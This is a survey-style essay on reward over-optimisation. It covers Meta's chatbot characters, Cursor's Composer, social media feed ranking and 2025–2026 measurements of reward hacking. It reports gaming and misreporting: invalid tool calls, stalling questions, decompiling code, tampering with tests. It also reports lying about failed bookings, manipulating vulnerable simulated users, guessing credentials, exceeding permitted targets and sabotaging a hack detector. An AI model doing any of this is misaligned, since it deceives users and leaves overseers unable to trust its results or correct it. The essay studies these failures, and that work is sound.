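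*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind these characters. For each version, Meta gathered fresh conversations, had annotators compare replies, trained new reward models and tuned the chatbot against them. Seven-day A/B tests of newly deployed versions measured breadth (how regularly people used the characters) and depth (how much the characters' users engaged with them). Seven of the eight versions deployed after the public launch in July 2024 improved on both. The largest gains over a previous version were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

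Version 12 was the exception. On conversations from real users, the reward model rated its replies higher than those of the previous version 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50–65%, but on internal conversations it did so only 43.7% of the time. In the A/B test, breadth hardly changed (+0.05%) and depth fell by 2.9%. The test revealed over-optimisation of a reward model in a product with millions of users.

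Meta responded by deciding that the reward model's preference for a new version should stay below 65%, ideally around 60%, and that a large gap between the two sets of conversations is a warning. The next three versions improved engagement again, which Nie and colleagues take as confirmation. This is weak evidence, because if each release had a one-in-eight chance of failing whatever Meta did, three successes in a row would still happen about two-thirds of the time.

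The limit is a workable estimate of where over-optimisation begins. Maier and colleagues doubted that anyone could know this point in advance, and Meta didn't, but it found the estimate after one failure, with little harm done. It could do this because it could measure its target, engagement, within a week and see when the reward model stopped predicting it.

Engagement is harder to check against users' well-being. Nie and colleagues judged their models on engagement, safety and how well the characters followed instructions. The rate of instruction violations fell from 26.6% to 5.8%, an improvement most users would want. But the study did not set out to measure whether people were better off for talking to the characters more. Its fix keeps the reward model in line with engagement, and engagement remains the proxy.

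### Retraining a coding agent every five hours

Cursor's coding agent, Composer, has more demanding users, because programmers can often tell quickly whether an edit works. Jackson and colleagues measured modest gains from retraining it on users' responses. Edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied messages fell slightly, and waiting times fell by 10.3%.

The model also found two ways to raise its reward without doing the work. The first involved tool calls, the commands it issues to read files or run programs. Cursor at first discarded any training example with an invalid call. Suppose a success earns 1 point and a failure loses 1. On a task where the model succeeds 30% of the time, a real attempt scores −0.4 on average, while an invalid call scores 0. The model learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting an invalid call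 as a failure, which made a real attempt the better choice whenever it had a chance of success.

The second exploit was harder to remove. Part of the reward depended on the edits the model made, and the model learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. Cursor couldn't treat every question as a failure, because an ambiguous request often calls for one. The company noticed the exploit when it monitored how often the model edited code, and adjusted the reward until the rate stabilised. Jackson and colleagues write that the rate would have dropped steeply without a change.

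This exploit could also have inflated the 2.28% improvement, one of the headline gains. If a model attempts only safe edits, more of its edits will survive, even though it leaves more of the work to the user. The improvement is convincing only if the model kept attempting difficult edits at the same rate, and the published A/B results don't include that rate.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking a bigger risk but also easier to catch. A benchmark just records a higher score, whereas real users complain, so each exploit becomes a bug report. This seems right for broken tool calls, because the user can see that nothing happened. Users are less likely to complain about a reasonable-sounding question, and Cursor caught that exploit through its own monitoring.

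They also argue that frequent retraining reduces over-optimisation, because the model learns from reactions to its current behaviour instead of to an older version's. This resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's advice to keep revising the proxy. However, Cursor typically gets its feedback within an hour of an edit, too soon to show whether the code will be easy to maintain a year later. Jackson and colleagues expect the feedback to improve as agents take on longer tasks and users judge finished work.

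Later reports from Cursor describe similar problems in training on simulated tasks, where no users are involved. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says that the model began to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments, or to use the terminal for everything instead of its other tools. The team added further rewards to correct such habits. In May 2026, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reported more elaborate workarounds. One kind of exercise asked the model to rebuild a feature that had been removed from a program. In one task, the model worked out the format of a leftover cache to recover a deleted function's signature. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct software it was missing. Cursor found both workarounds with automated monitoring agents.

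Replacing users with tests therefore doesn't remove the problem. But Cursor reports that each version of Composer was substantially better than the last, so the exploits it found don't show that the system got worse overall. This resembles the growing circle in the first section, where the goal could rise every year despite over-optimisation.

### Harm to a few users

Faults that affect everyone, like HH's flattery, are the easiest to detect. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training on feedback could produce a fault that affects only a few people. They started with Llama 3 8B, a small model that had already received safety training, and used other models to play its users and rate its replies. After each round, they trained Llama on the highest- and lowest-rated conversations.

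In four settings, users talked about their problems as they might to a therapist, asked for help with a booking, sought advice on risky choices, or asked about politics. The booking tool failed, but users did not see this. Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage harmful habits when users rewarded encouragement, and to claim that failed bookings had gone through.

At first every simulated user could be won over in this way. Williams and colleagues then made the therapy setting more realistic by making as few as 2% of users susceptible. These users' background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot. The model learned to recognise them and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The result held when the descriptions no longer called these users gullible.

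A model trained on paid raters' judgments has less opportunity to tailor its answers to the person judging them, because it usually has no information about that person. It can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. A user reveals a good deal over a conversation, and more if the chatbot has a memory.

The safeguards had mixed results. Adding standard safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data. Using GPT-4o-mini to filter out harmful conversations before training helped in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model began to talk users out of travelling instead, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. GPT-4o-mini often failed to flag this as harmful.

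Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also did not detect the change. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored about the same as the original. Adding safety data improved the scores of harmful models, so these tests would have falsely reassured a developer who relied on them.

The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce targeting without anyone intending it, but it provides much less evidence about how likely this is in a real product. Williams and colleagues wrote the simulated users so that harmful replies would earn the best ratings, and they concede that the setting on risky choices was unrealistic. User feedback was the only reward in the basic experiments, whereas OpenAI and Meta combine it with other rewards. The effect also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, but the largest of those had 27 billion parameters. No real users took part, partly for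 ethical reasons, though Williams and colleagues cite another team's study in which training on human ratings led models to mislead real evaluators.

Nothing published about GPT-4o shows that it singled out vulnerable people, and HH flattered everyone. But such targeting could be hard to detect. A random sample of 1,000 conversations from the simulated therapy service would include about 20 with vulnerable users, enough for a careful reader to notice a problem. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT users, about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If they took part in 0.07% of conversations, about half of all random samples of 1,000 would include none of their conversations. A developer would have to look for these conversations deliberately, as OpenAI began to do after the events of 2025.

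### The cases that go unreported

These accounts include only the exploits that somebody found. Cursor's post describes two, but readers can't tell from it whether those were all of them or a small fraction. The companies also chose what to publish. A successful repair makes a better story than a fault that persists, so the accounts make repair look too easy. Companies may also see little reason to write about a product that never had a serious problem, which would make failure look too common.

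Counting releases doesn't solve this, because the two companies' failures can't be averaged into a failure rate. One of Meta's eight deployed versions failed, judged by engagement. By Altman's account, at least two of OpenAI's updates to GPT-4o were too sycophantic, but that is a judgement about quality, and OpenAI has not said how the others would have scored on a test it didn't yet have. The companies also don't track a single measure of the goal across several years of growth, which would be needed to see whether pressure rises with the number of users.

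OpenAI's case was the only one in which reporters had enough sources to check the company's version of events. OpenAI had written that users were back on an earlier model "with more balanced responses". The reporters learned that employees had discussed HH's sycophancy before the launch, and that the earlier model was sycophantic too.

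## What recommender systems show

Outsiders can check much more about recommender systems than about chatbots. For over a decade, Facebook, YouTube, Twitter (renamed X in 2023) and their competitors have chosen what people see by predicting what they will click, share or watch. Some of the platforms' internal experiments have leaked, and academics have learned to alter people's feeds without a platform's help. But researchers have to decide what a feed is for before they can tell whether optimising engagement does harm. They have measured what users say they want to see, users' well-being, and affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other.

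### How a feed scores a post

When someone opens a feed, software gathers candidate posts, and a model predicts how likely that person is to like, reply to or share each one, among other actions. The platform multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds up the results for each post and generally puts the highest-scoring posts first. This selection happens every time the feed loads, so the pressure to optimise this score doesn't depend on how often the company updates its model.

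In 2023 Twitter published the weights its recommender system gave to different kinds of engagement. According to *Engagement Weight Calculator*, a web page about them, the model predicted 15 kinds of engagement and gave a like a weight of 0.5, a repost 1 and a reply 13.5. Suppose the model makes these (invented) predictions for two posts about a new cycle lane, one a map of the route and the other an insult aimed at cyclists.

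| | Map | Insult |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 10% | 2% |
| Chance of a repost | 1% | 1% |
| Chance of a reply | 0.2% | 1% |
| Score if a reply counts for 13.5 | 0.087 | 0.155 |
| Score if a reply counts for 1 | 0.062 | 0.030 |

Twitter's weights rank the insult first, but if the company cut the weight on replies below 5, the map would rank first with the same users and predictions.

A formula can also count signs of dislike. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us* notes that Twitter gave a high weight to the chance that a user would click "not interested". If the insult had a 0.2% chance of such a click, weighted at −50, its score would drop to 0.055, below the map's 0.087.

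The same analysis described it as a good thing that X apparently didn't predict whether a user would merely pause over a post, because people pause over trashy posts they would never share. X has since added such a prediction. According to xAI's *X algorithm*, the company's description of its 2026 code, the score is still a weighted combination of predicted engagements. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an independent reading of that code, reports a weight of 0.004 for each second of predicted viewing, so ten seconds would add 0.04, as much as an 8% chance of a like. X has moved towards a more passive measure of interest, though the weights alone don't show how much this changes anyone's feed.

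*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of how platforms choose their weights, drawing on leaked documents and a workshop of 18 people, most of them from industry. A real formula often has hundreds of extra terms. Companies typically test a change for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. They may also withhold new features from a group of users for six to twelve months to measure the overall effect of a team's work. A company that wants people to keep using its product for years may therefore choose most of its changes based on their effects over two weeks or less.

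Platforms also struggle to find the weights that would keep the most users in the long run, even if competition pushes them to maximise retention. Testing many combinations would take too many large, lengthy experiments, and ordinary usage data give biased estimates.

### What engagement ranking selects

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested whether Twitter's ranking gave users what they said they wanted. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm picked for each of 806 users and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. Each user then rated the tweets from both lists in random order, without being told which list each came from.

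The tweets Twitter's algorithm chose expressed more anger than the most recent tweets (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (0.24). They also left readers feeling worse about that side (0.17). When Milli and colleagues asked people whether they wanted to see tweets like these, the algorithm's choices scored slightly higher than the recent tweets overall (0.06) but lower for political tweets (0.18). Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it. Engagement ranking therefore raised the proxy and, on average, slightly improved what users said they valued, but by that measure it did net harm for political tweets.

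The audit was a snapshot of people recruited online, and it compared the algorithm with a feed that the algorithm had already influenced. People follow accounts that the algorithm shows them, and authors learn to write what it promotes. The long-term effect could therefore be larger than the audit found.

#### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In 2018, Facebook reorganised its feed around what it called meaningful social interactions. This goal was broader than clicks or viewing time, but Facebook still had to measure it by counting things such as comments, so the change replaced one set of narrow measures with another. When Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced the change, he said he expected people to spend less time on the site. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, quotes Jeff Allen, a former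 Facebook data scientist, who thought Twitter's heavy weighting of replies was very similar to Facebook's approach.

Cunningham and colleagues cite leaked analyses which found that high-engagement Facebook posts about politics and health tended to be low quality. In another leaked analysis, from 2020, users rated whether posts were good or bad for the world. Posts with very high reach, especially the top 1–2%, got fewer "good" ratings and more "bad" ones than average. That fits the extremal form of Goodhart's law. Facebook kept the new approach for years, but in 2021 it stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts. Two other platforms at the workshop also ranked political and health content differently from other content.

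Facebook's own experiments found little effect on individual users. Compared with people whose feeds had not changed, 0.5% more users reported the highest level of satisfaction. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being after six months. If the groups were equal in size, the survey would probably have detected an average difference of 0.02 standard deviations, so any average harm was very small.

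But an average can hide a serious effect on a few people. A fall of 0.2 standard deviations for one user in twenty would lower the average by only 0.01. The experiment also could not detect changes that affected everyone. If newspapers and politicians wrote angrier posts to suit the new ranking, people in the comparison group saw those posts too.

### Turning the algorithm off

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a mostly chronological feed for three months. It had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023) reports a related three-month experiment with 23,377 users, which reduced how much people saw from sources that shared their politics. It also found no effect on polarisation.

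These results count against the popular idea that engagement ranking is a major cause of political hostility. But removing the ranking also removed some protection, because engagement-ranked feeds include terms that demote bad material. On the chronological feed, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for caution. In the summer of 2023, the researchers paid X users to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and shifted opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. Switching from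 the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no detectable effect on opinions. Neither switch changed affective polarisation.

This is probably because the algorithm had introduced people to new accounts, especially those of conservative activists, and people who followed those accounts kept seeing their posts after the algorithm was off. An experiment that only turns an algorithm off can therefore miss an effect that happened years earlier. However, only 24% of participants had been using the chronological feed at the start, and they may differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure. The result suggests that removing the pressure to optimise may not undo its effects, although a shift to the right isn't necessarily a harm and may reflect the owner's preferences as well as optimisation for engagement.

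In this experiment, turning the algorithm off reduced engagement by 0.06 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), a modelling study of retweets, estimates that a chronological feed would lower engagement on average but raise it in about a third of months. The platforms' own records, which track behaviour directly, show much larger drops in engagement.

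### Asking users what they value

Platforms can also keep their ranking systems and change what those systems predict. YouTube asks a small share of viewers to rate videos, trains a model to predict how everyone else would answer, and includes those predictions in its ranking. This is a broader measure than watch time, because people can watch a video to the end and still think it was a waste of time. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used surveys about individual posts or videos.

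Predictions of survey answers are rough. One platform reported a correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. If both followed bell curves, choosing the top 1% of posts by predicted answer would raise the average actual answer by about 0.5 standard deviations, compared with 2.7 for perfect predictions. That is still useful. However, small changes in a question's wording can alter the answers a lot, and most people choose 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. One YouTube survey tried to reduce this clustering with options that ran from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding".

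Survey predictions can reduce some harms quickly. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predictions of whether users would find political posts worth their time, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. There is no clear public evidence of how survey predictions affect use. Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, but other surveys did not. YouTube has kept its surveys, though outsiders can't tell how much weight it gives them relative to watch time.

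Users' stated preferences are an imperfect goal too. Milli and colleagues selected the ten tweets each person liked best out of roughly twenty that person had rated. The result was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's selection, mainly because it left out tweets from the other side. Attacks on the reader's own side became rarer, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply without this side effect. So even a feed that matched users' wishes exactly could be one-sided, and the researchers had to add a second measure of their own to correct that.

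### Reordering feeds from outside

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, used a browser extension to reorder users' feeds on X in the months before the 2024 US election. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic behaviour. For a week, the extension moved these posts down for some users and added more of them for others. In total, 1,256 people finished the study.

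People who saw fewer such posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Both estimates were uncertain, and the first could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1. But the opposite effects in the two groups strengthen the case that the posts caused the change. A platform can therefore affect polarisation by targeting particular content, even though switching to a chronological feed did not affect it.

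In the 2024 version of the study, the effects on engagement were too small to distinguish from chance. The version later published in *Science* found that people with cleaner feeds spent less time on X and gave fewer likes, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*. ScienceBlog reports that they also saw fewer posts but engaged with those posts at a slightly higher rate.

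#### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment that compared five ways of ranking feeds. The researchers chose three through a competition and two themselves. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to one of the five or to their normal feeds. Each method changed feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit at the same time. The experiment ran for six months from September 2024. The table gives the effect on polarisation in standard deviations and on use in minutes per day. On the computers that the researchers tracked, participants averaged about 5.5 minutes a day on Facebook, 3 on X and 1.8 on Reddit.

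| What the new ranking did | Polarisation | Facebook | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved up posts showing compassion, curiosity or reasoning | −0.015 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Did the same and moved down insults and outrage | −0.042 | −0.37 | +0.48 | −0.22 |
| Replaced political posts with ones that defied party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.46 | +0.36 | −0.14 |
| Replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both parties | −0.011 | +0.06 | −0.51 | +0.01 |
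| Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets | −0.044 | −0.38 | +0.19 | −0.04 |

Only the second and fifth rankings reduced polarisation by a statistically significant amount. Across all five, the reduction was 0.027 standard deviations, or about 1.5 degrees on the 100-degree scale. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being, empathy, support for political violence or knowledge of the news.

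Users also reported slightly worse experiences overall (by 0.038 standard deviations), mainly because of the rankings that added news or challenged stereotypes. The news ranking was among the best at reducing polarisation and the worst for users' experience. The ranking that moved insults down reduced polarisation almost as much without significantly worsening users' experience.

Stray and colleagues conclude that such changes need not conflict with a business that depends on engagement. That is plausible for X, where four of the five rankings increased use, but less convincing for Facebook, where four of the five reduced use by roughly 6–8%. For X, the separate results for each ranking are a safer guide than the headline result of an extra 0.32 minutes a day across all five. That figure matches the one for the first two rankings combined, while a simple average of the five is 0.13. Differences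 in how the analysis weights each group might explain some of the gap.

Two other features of the design make the results on use uncertain. Because all three feeds changed at once, some of the extra time on X may have come from people spending less time on Facebook or Reddit. The extension also didn't work on phones, where people do most of their browsing. Someone who disliked the altered Facebook feed could have switched to the usual one on a phone, so Facebook's true loss might be smaller or larger than the table shows.

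### Whether restraint survives competition

Neither browser-extension experiment forced a platform to choose between its proxy and its users' interests. Companies' internal experiments are more informative about that choice, and Cunningham and colleagues collected several.

| Change | Effect on use | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube added watch time to clicks as a target (2012) | Clicks fell at first, but retention rose in the long run | Kept the change |
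| YouTube demoted "trashy" videos | Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but had recovered and overtaken the comparison group's after three months | Still used labels for tabloid-style content in 2021 |
| Facebook removed many quality terms, such as clickbait penalties, for a test group | Impressions were up about 0.4% after a month, but overall activity was lower after two years | Kept the quality terms for other users |
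| Facebook tested a partly chronological feed (2018) | Time spent was down 3% after ten days and still falling | Kept engagement ranking |
| Facebook and Instagram tested mostly chronological feeds (2020) | Time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months | Kept engagement ranking |
| Twitter kept a group of users on a chronological feed from 2016 | They saw about 38% fewer posts per day | Kept engagement ranking as the default |

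Giving up engagement ranking altogether caused a large and lasting loss. Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, LinkedIn and Reddit all moved to ranking by predicted engagement, the last of them in 2021. The economic form of the inevitability claim predicts this shift. The alternative feeds that European law requires may do little to change this, because research on Twitter in 2022 found that only 1–10% of users chose the chronological feed.

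By contrast, Facebook's demotion of clickbait and YouTube's demotion of trashy videos seemed to hurt each company in the short run but later helped it keep its users. A manager who relied on a two-week test would have rejected YouTube's change and reversed Facebook's. Losing users therefore played the same role as the penalty in the earlier two-firm example, but the companies had to wait months or years to see the effect.

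The evidence for this is encouraging but thin. YouTube's figures come from one of its own executives, and companies have more reason to publicise restraint that succeeded than restraint they abandoned. Workshop participants generally believed that many quality measures raise long-term retention, but most of the experiments behind that belief are private.

Long-run retention is a better proxy than clicks because it falls when people get fed up and leave. But retention figures look the same whether someone returns to a feed every day because it is worthwhile or because checking it has become a habit they would like to break. Retention also leaves out harm to other people. Unlike El and Zou's simulated audiences, real users can leave a feed full of clickbait, but they have less reason to leave one that makes them dislike their neighbours' politics, particularly if they enjoy it.

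A company that wanted to reduce political hostility would also struggle to measure its progress. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes usually shift broad outcomes such as polarisation and well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations within six months. A company would need more than 20,000 answers from each group to have a good chance of detecting, in a single survey, an effect as small as the one in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. Large platforms can run surveys that large, but their usual measures of success give them no reason to. YouTube has shown that a narrower aim is feasible by changing its recommendations to reduce how much unhealthy content the most exposed 5% of users saw, instead of targeting the average.

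X is the hardest case to reconcile with the view that competition forces every platform to maximise engagement. If Stray and colleagues' results also hold on phones, X could have made its feed less hostile and gained users' time as well. X would then have been inside the circle described earlier, which has a trade-off only at its edge. A company under relentless pressure to maximise engagement should already have found such an improvement. Piccardi and colleagues later found that people spent less time on X when hostile posts were moved down, which is evidence against such an improvement. Their treatment lasted only a week, though, and users can take about three months to adjust to a new ranking. X could settle the question by testing the same change on phones for six months.

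## Whether repairs keep pace as models grow more capable

YouTube could wait months to learn whether a change to its feed had worked, because its videos and viewers stayed much the same. AI developers have less time, because they repair a test or a reward signal for one model and a few months later use it to train a more capable one. Pessimists expect each repair to lead to a new exploit, much as Cursor's coding agent found further workarounds after the company had fixed the first two. They also expect more capable models to find exploits faster than developers can remove them. Optimists expect better evaluators and better-trained models to reduce the problem.

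*Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design*, a blog post from August 2026, takes the pessimistic side. Its author had warned a year earlier about reward hacking in models trained against automatic checks, and writes that the problem now seems "substantially worse and more sophisticated with scale". The main example is an OpenAI model that hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Optimists can point out that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released later, never went beyond its permitted target in a test inspired by that incident.

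### Why repairs might not last

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, the April 2026 survey, adds co-adaptation as a third force, alongside the compression of goals into scores and the amplification of whatever exploits those scores. In co-adaptation, the model and the evaluator keep changing in response to each other. Developers fix the evaluator, train the model against the new version and then fix the evaluator again. According to the survey, this cycle often stabilises the evaluator's blind spots instead of removing them.

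On this account, exploits become more serious as models improve. A weak model pads its answers because raters prefer longer ones. A stronger model may invent plausible reasoning or exploit a particular judge's biases, and an agent with access to its own tests may alter them. The survey calls reward hacking "the inevitable consequence of optimization under information bottlenecks".

It also cites two discouraging findings about whether better evaluators will solve the problem. Retraining a reward model on fresh human feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the one before. Reward models that reason before giving a score do better than simpler ones on validation tests, but this advantage shrinks, and often reverses, once developers train a model against them.

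Wahi, whose September 2026 paper builds on the survey, replies that compression alone doesn't prove that hacking must occur. Wahi also distinguishes adaptation to a fixed evaluator from co-adaptation, in which developers revise the evaluator as they discover exploits. Gao and colleagues measured the rise and fall with fixed evaluators, so their result shows what can happen without repairs, but not whether repairs would have kept up.

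Performance on the intended goal doesn't necessarily decline, even when the evaluator stays fixed. The survey cites research on best-of-n sampling as showing that early improvement followed by decline is inevitable for a broad class of methods. Wahi notes that the same research describes conditions under which performance keeps improving, falls from the start, or falls and then recovers.

Suppose a set of training tasks contains 100 flaws, and the developer's checks find and fix the 40 that are easiest to find. A model that can find only the easiest 30 has nothing left to exploit, but one that can find the easiest 60 can exploit 20, unless the developer improves the checks to catch those too. More capable models therefore hack more only if they improve faster than the checks, or if developers add new flaws faster than they remove old ones. The falling coverage that Wang and Huang predict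 for agents with many tools is one reason to expect more hacking.

Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. According to their *System Card* (2026), Anthropic noticed during training that some tasks in which the model operates a computer were rewarding it for guessing login details. The company had checked these tasks using older models that couldn't find some of the exploits, and it hadn't rechecked old tasks after improving its procedures. When it audited every computer-use environment, it found that around half either rewarded hacking or left an opening for it. It removed those environments from future training runs until it could improve them.

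Anthropic also found that weaker models, given much more computing time and suitable instructions, can discover more of the exploits that later models will use. This supports the optimists, because it means a checker can be less capable than the model it checks. But the repair came too late for the model in training. In tests where a login screen blocked the task, Mythos 5.1 and every other production Claude model tried to guess the login details in every run.

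### Rates measured in 2025

In June 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, published some of the first reward hacking rates for a leading model. Its *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* reports that an early version of OpenAI's o3 hacked in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a large set of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a smaller set of AI research tasks, hacking was more than 43 times as common, which implies at least 30% of runs. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually hacked in every run. METR suggests that the rate was higher on RE-Bench partly because the model could see the whole scoring program, though the tasks were also harder.

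o3 could often identify that users wouldn't want it to cheat. After one hack, METR asked it ten times whether its plan matched the user's intention, and it answered no every time. On the task where METR tried telling it not to cheat, the instruction made almost no difference, and o3 still hacked in most of the 20 runs.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, October 2025) measures cheating more directly. It alters the tests for existing programming tasks so that the tests contradict the written instructions. A model can pass such a test only by violating the instructions, so its pass rate is its cheating rate. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of one set of tasks, adapted from real software repairs, and more capable models generally cheated more. But on a set of shorter programming problems, a stricter instruction reduced GPT-5's rate from over 85% to about 1%. This kind of instruction had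 almost no effect on o3 in a different setting.

### Comparisons between models in 2026

In June 2026, a year after its o3 study, METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software. METR didn't publish a percentage, but the cheating made its main measurement unusable. That measurement estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

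Other sources give rates for an earlier and a later model on the same test. *Reward Hacking*, a page of notes on Anthropic's April 2026 system card, covers coding and computer-use tasks that no model can complete honestly. Anthropic's September card gives rates during training. OpenAI tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it had permission to work on. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports results from a benchmark made up mostly of tasks designed to tempt a model into cheating.

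| Date (2026) | Test | What the percentage counts | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Impossible coding problems | Hacking | 45.0% (Opus 4.6) | 37.5% (Mythos Preview) |
| April | The same, with an instruction not to hack | Hacking | 37.5% (Opus 4.6) | 20.0% (Mythos Preview) |
| April | Impossible computer-use tasks | Hacking | 24.0% (Opus 4.6) | 13.3% (Mythos Preview) |
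| April | The same, with an instruction not to hack | Hacking | 31.6% (Opus 4.6) | 3.8% (Mythos Preview) |
| September | Coding tasks in training | Episodes in which cheating earned a reward | 0.12–0.44% (Opus 4.6 to Fable 5) | 0.06% (Mythos 5.1) |
| September | Training tasks that several models shared | Episodes in which the model misreported its work | 0.59% (Opus 4.6) | 0.18% (Mythos 5.1) |
| At Astra's launch | Difficult or impossible tasks | Cases beyond the permitted target | 48% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 0% (GPT-6 Astra) |
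| November | Benchmark of tempting tasks | Runs with cheating | about 30% (Opus 5.5) | about 10% (Fable 5.2) |

The later model did better in every row, so a model can become more capable without hacking more. But every row except the last comes from a developer's tests of its own models. A score of zero also rules out less when there are fewer attempts. No violations in 100 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, and none in 1,000 with up to about 0.3%.

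Independent testing across companies is less encouraging. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model tested tried to cheat on some cybersecurity tasks. The rate of cheating showed no clear trend with capability. This is evidence against the prediction that hacking must rise with capability, but it also means that nobody can count on hacking to fall by itself. AISI concludes that the way a company trains a model strongly affects how much it cheats, which fits the large differences between OpenAI's models. It adds that the consequences could grow even if the rate stays constant, because a more capable model may find exploits that do more damage and are harder to detect.

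### One model, several rates

Mythos 5.1 earned a reward by cheating in about 0.06% of coding episodes during training, but it hacked in around 15% of runs on a new set of computer-use tests. These figures can't be compared directly, because the first measures successful cheating on ordinary training tasks, while the second comes from tests that Anthropic built after seeing what kinds of hack the training rewarded. Similarly, cheating rates of 76% for GPT-5 on *ImpossibleBench* and 37.5% for Mythos Preview on Anthropic's impossible coding problems don't show that cheating halved between 2025 and 2026, because the tasks, instructions and models all differed.

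On the training tasks that Mythos 5.1 shared with the most recent earlier models, Anthropic flagged attempts to cheat in about 20–28% of episodes for every model, with Mythos 5.1 the lowest. Attempts therefore fell by less than a third, while rewarded cheating on coding tasks fell by at least half. Some of the drop in rewarded cheating may come from graders that are harder to fool, rather than from a model that is less inclined to cheat. Denying reward to cheating is still useful because it stops training from strengthening the habit, but a user's own tests may be easier to fool than Anthropic's.

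Old tests can also stop detecting a problem that new ones reveal. Anthropic flagged no cases of Mythos 5.1 misusing passwords or other credentials in a fixed set of environments that the company has used since its earlier models. Across the model's full training mix, which included newer environments, the rate was 0.43%, counting attempts that the model later abandoned.

Figures from everyday use also need to be converted from completions to jobs. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Fable 5.1 and found that the model got around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single responses). An agent may produce hundreds of completions during one job. If a job takes 200 and the incidents are spread evenly, a rate of 0.01% means that about 2% of jobs contain an incident.

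### When hacking spreads to other behaviour

A low rate of hacking could still do serious harm if learning to hack changed how a model behaves elsewhere. Anthropic tested whether it does in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, November 2025). The researchers gave a base model information about possible hacks, through extra training documents or its instructions, and trained it on programming tasks that Anthropic had used in production and knew could be hacked.

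The model learned to hack, as the researchers expected. It also began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users and reasoning about harmful goals. When the researchers asked it to help write a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When asked simple questions about its goals, it often gave a reassuring reply while its private reasoning described a different aim.

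Standard safety training only partly fixed this. After the researchers rewarded good behaviour in ordinary chats, the model behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. A developer who tested only conversations would have thought the repair had succeeded.

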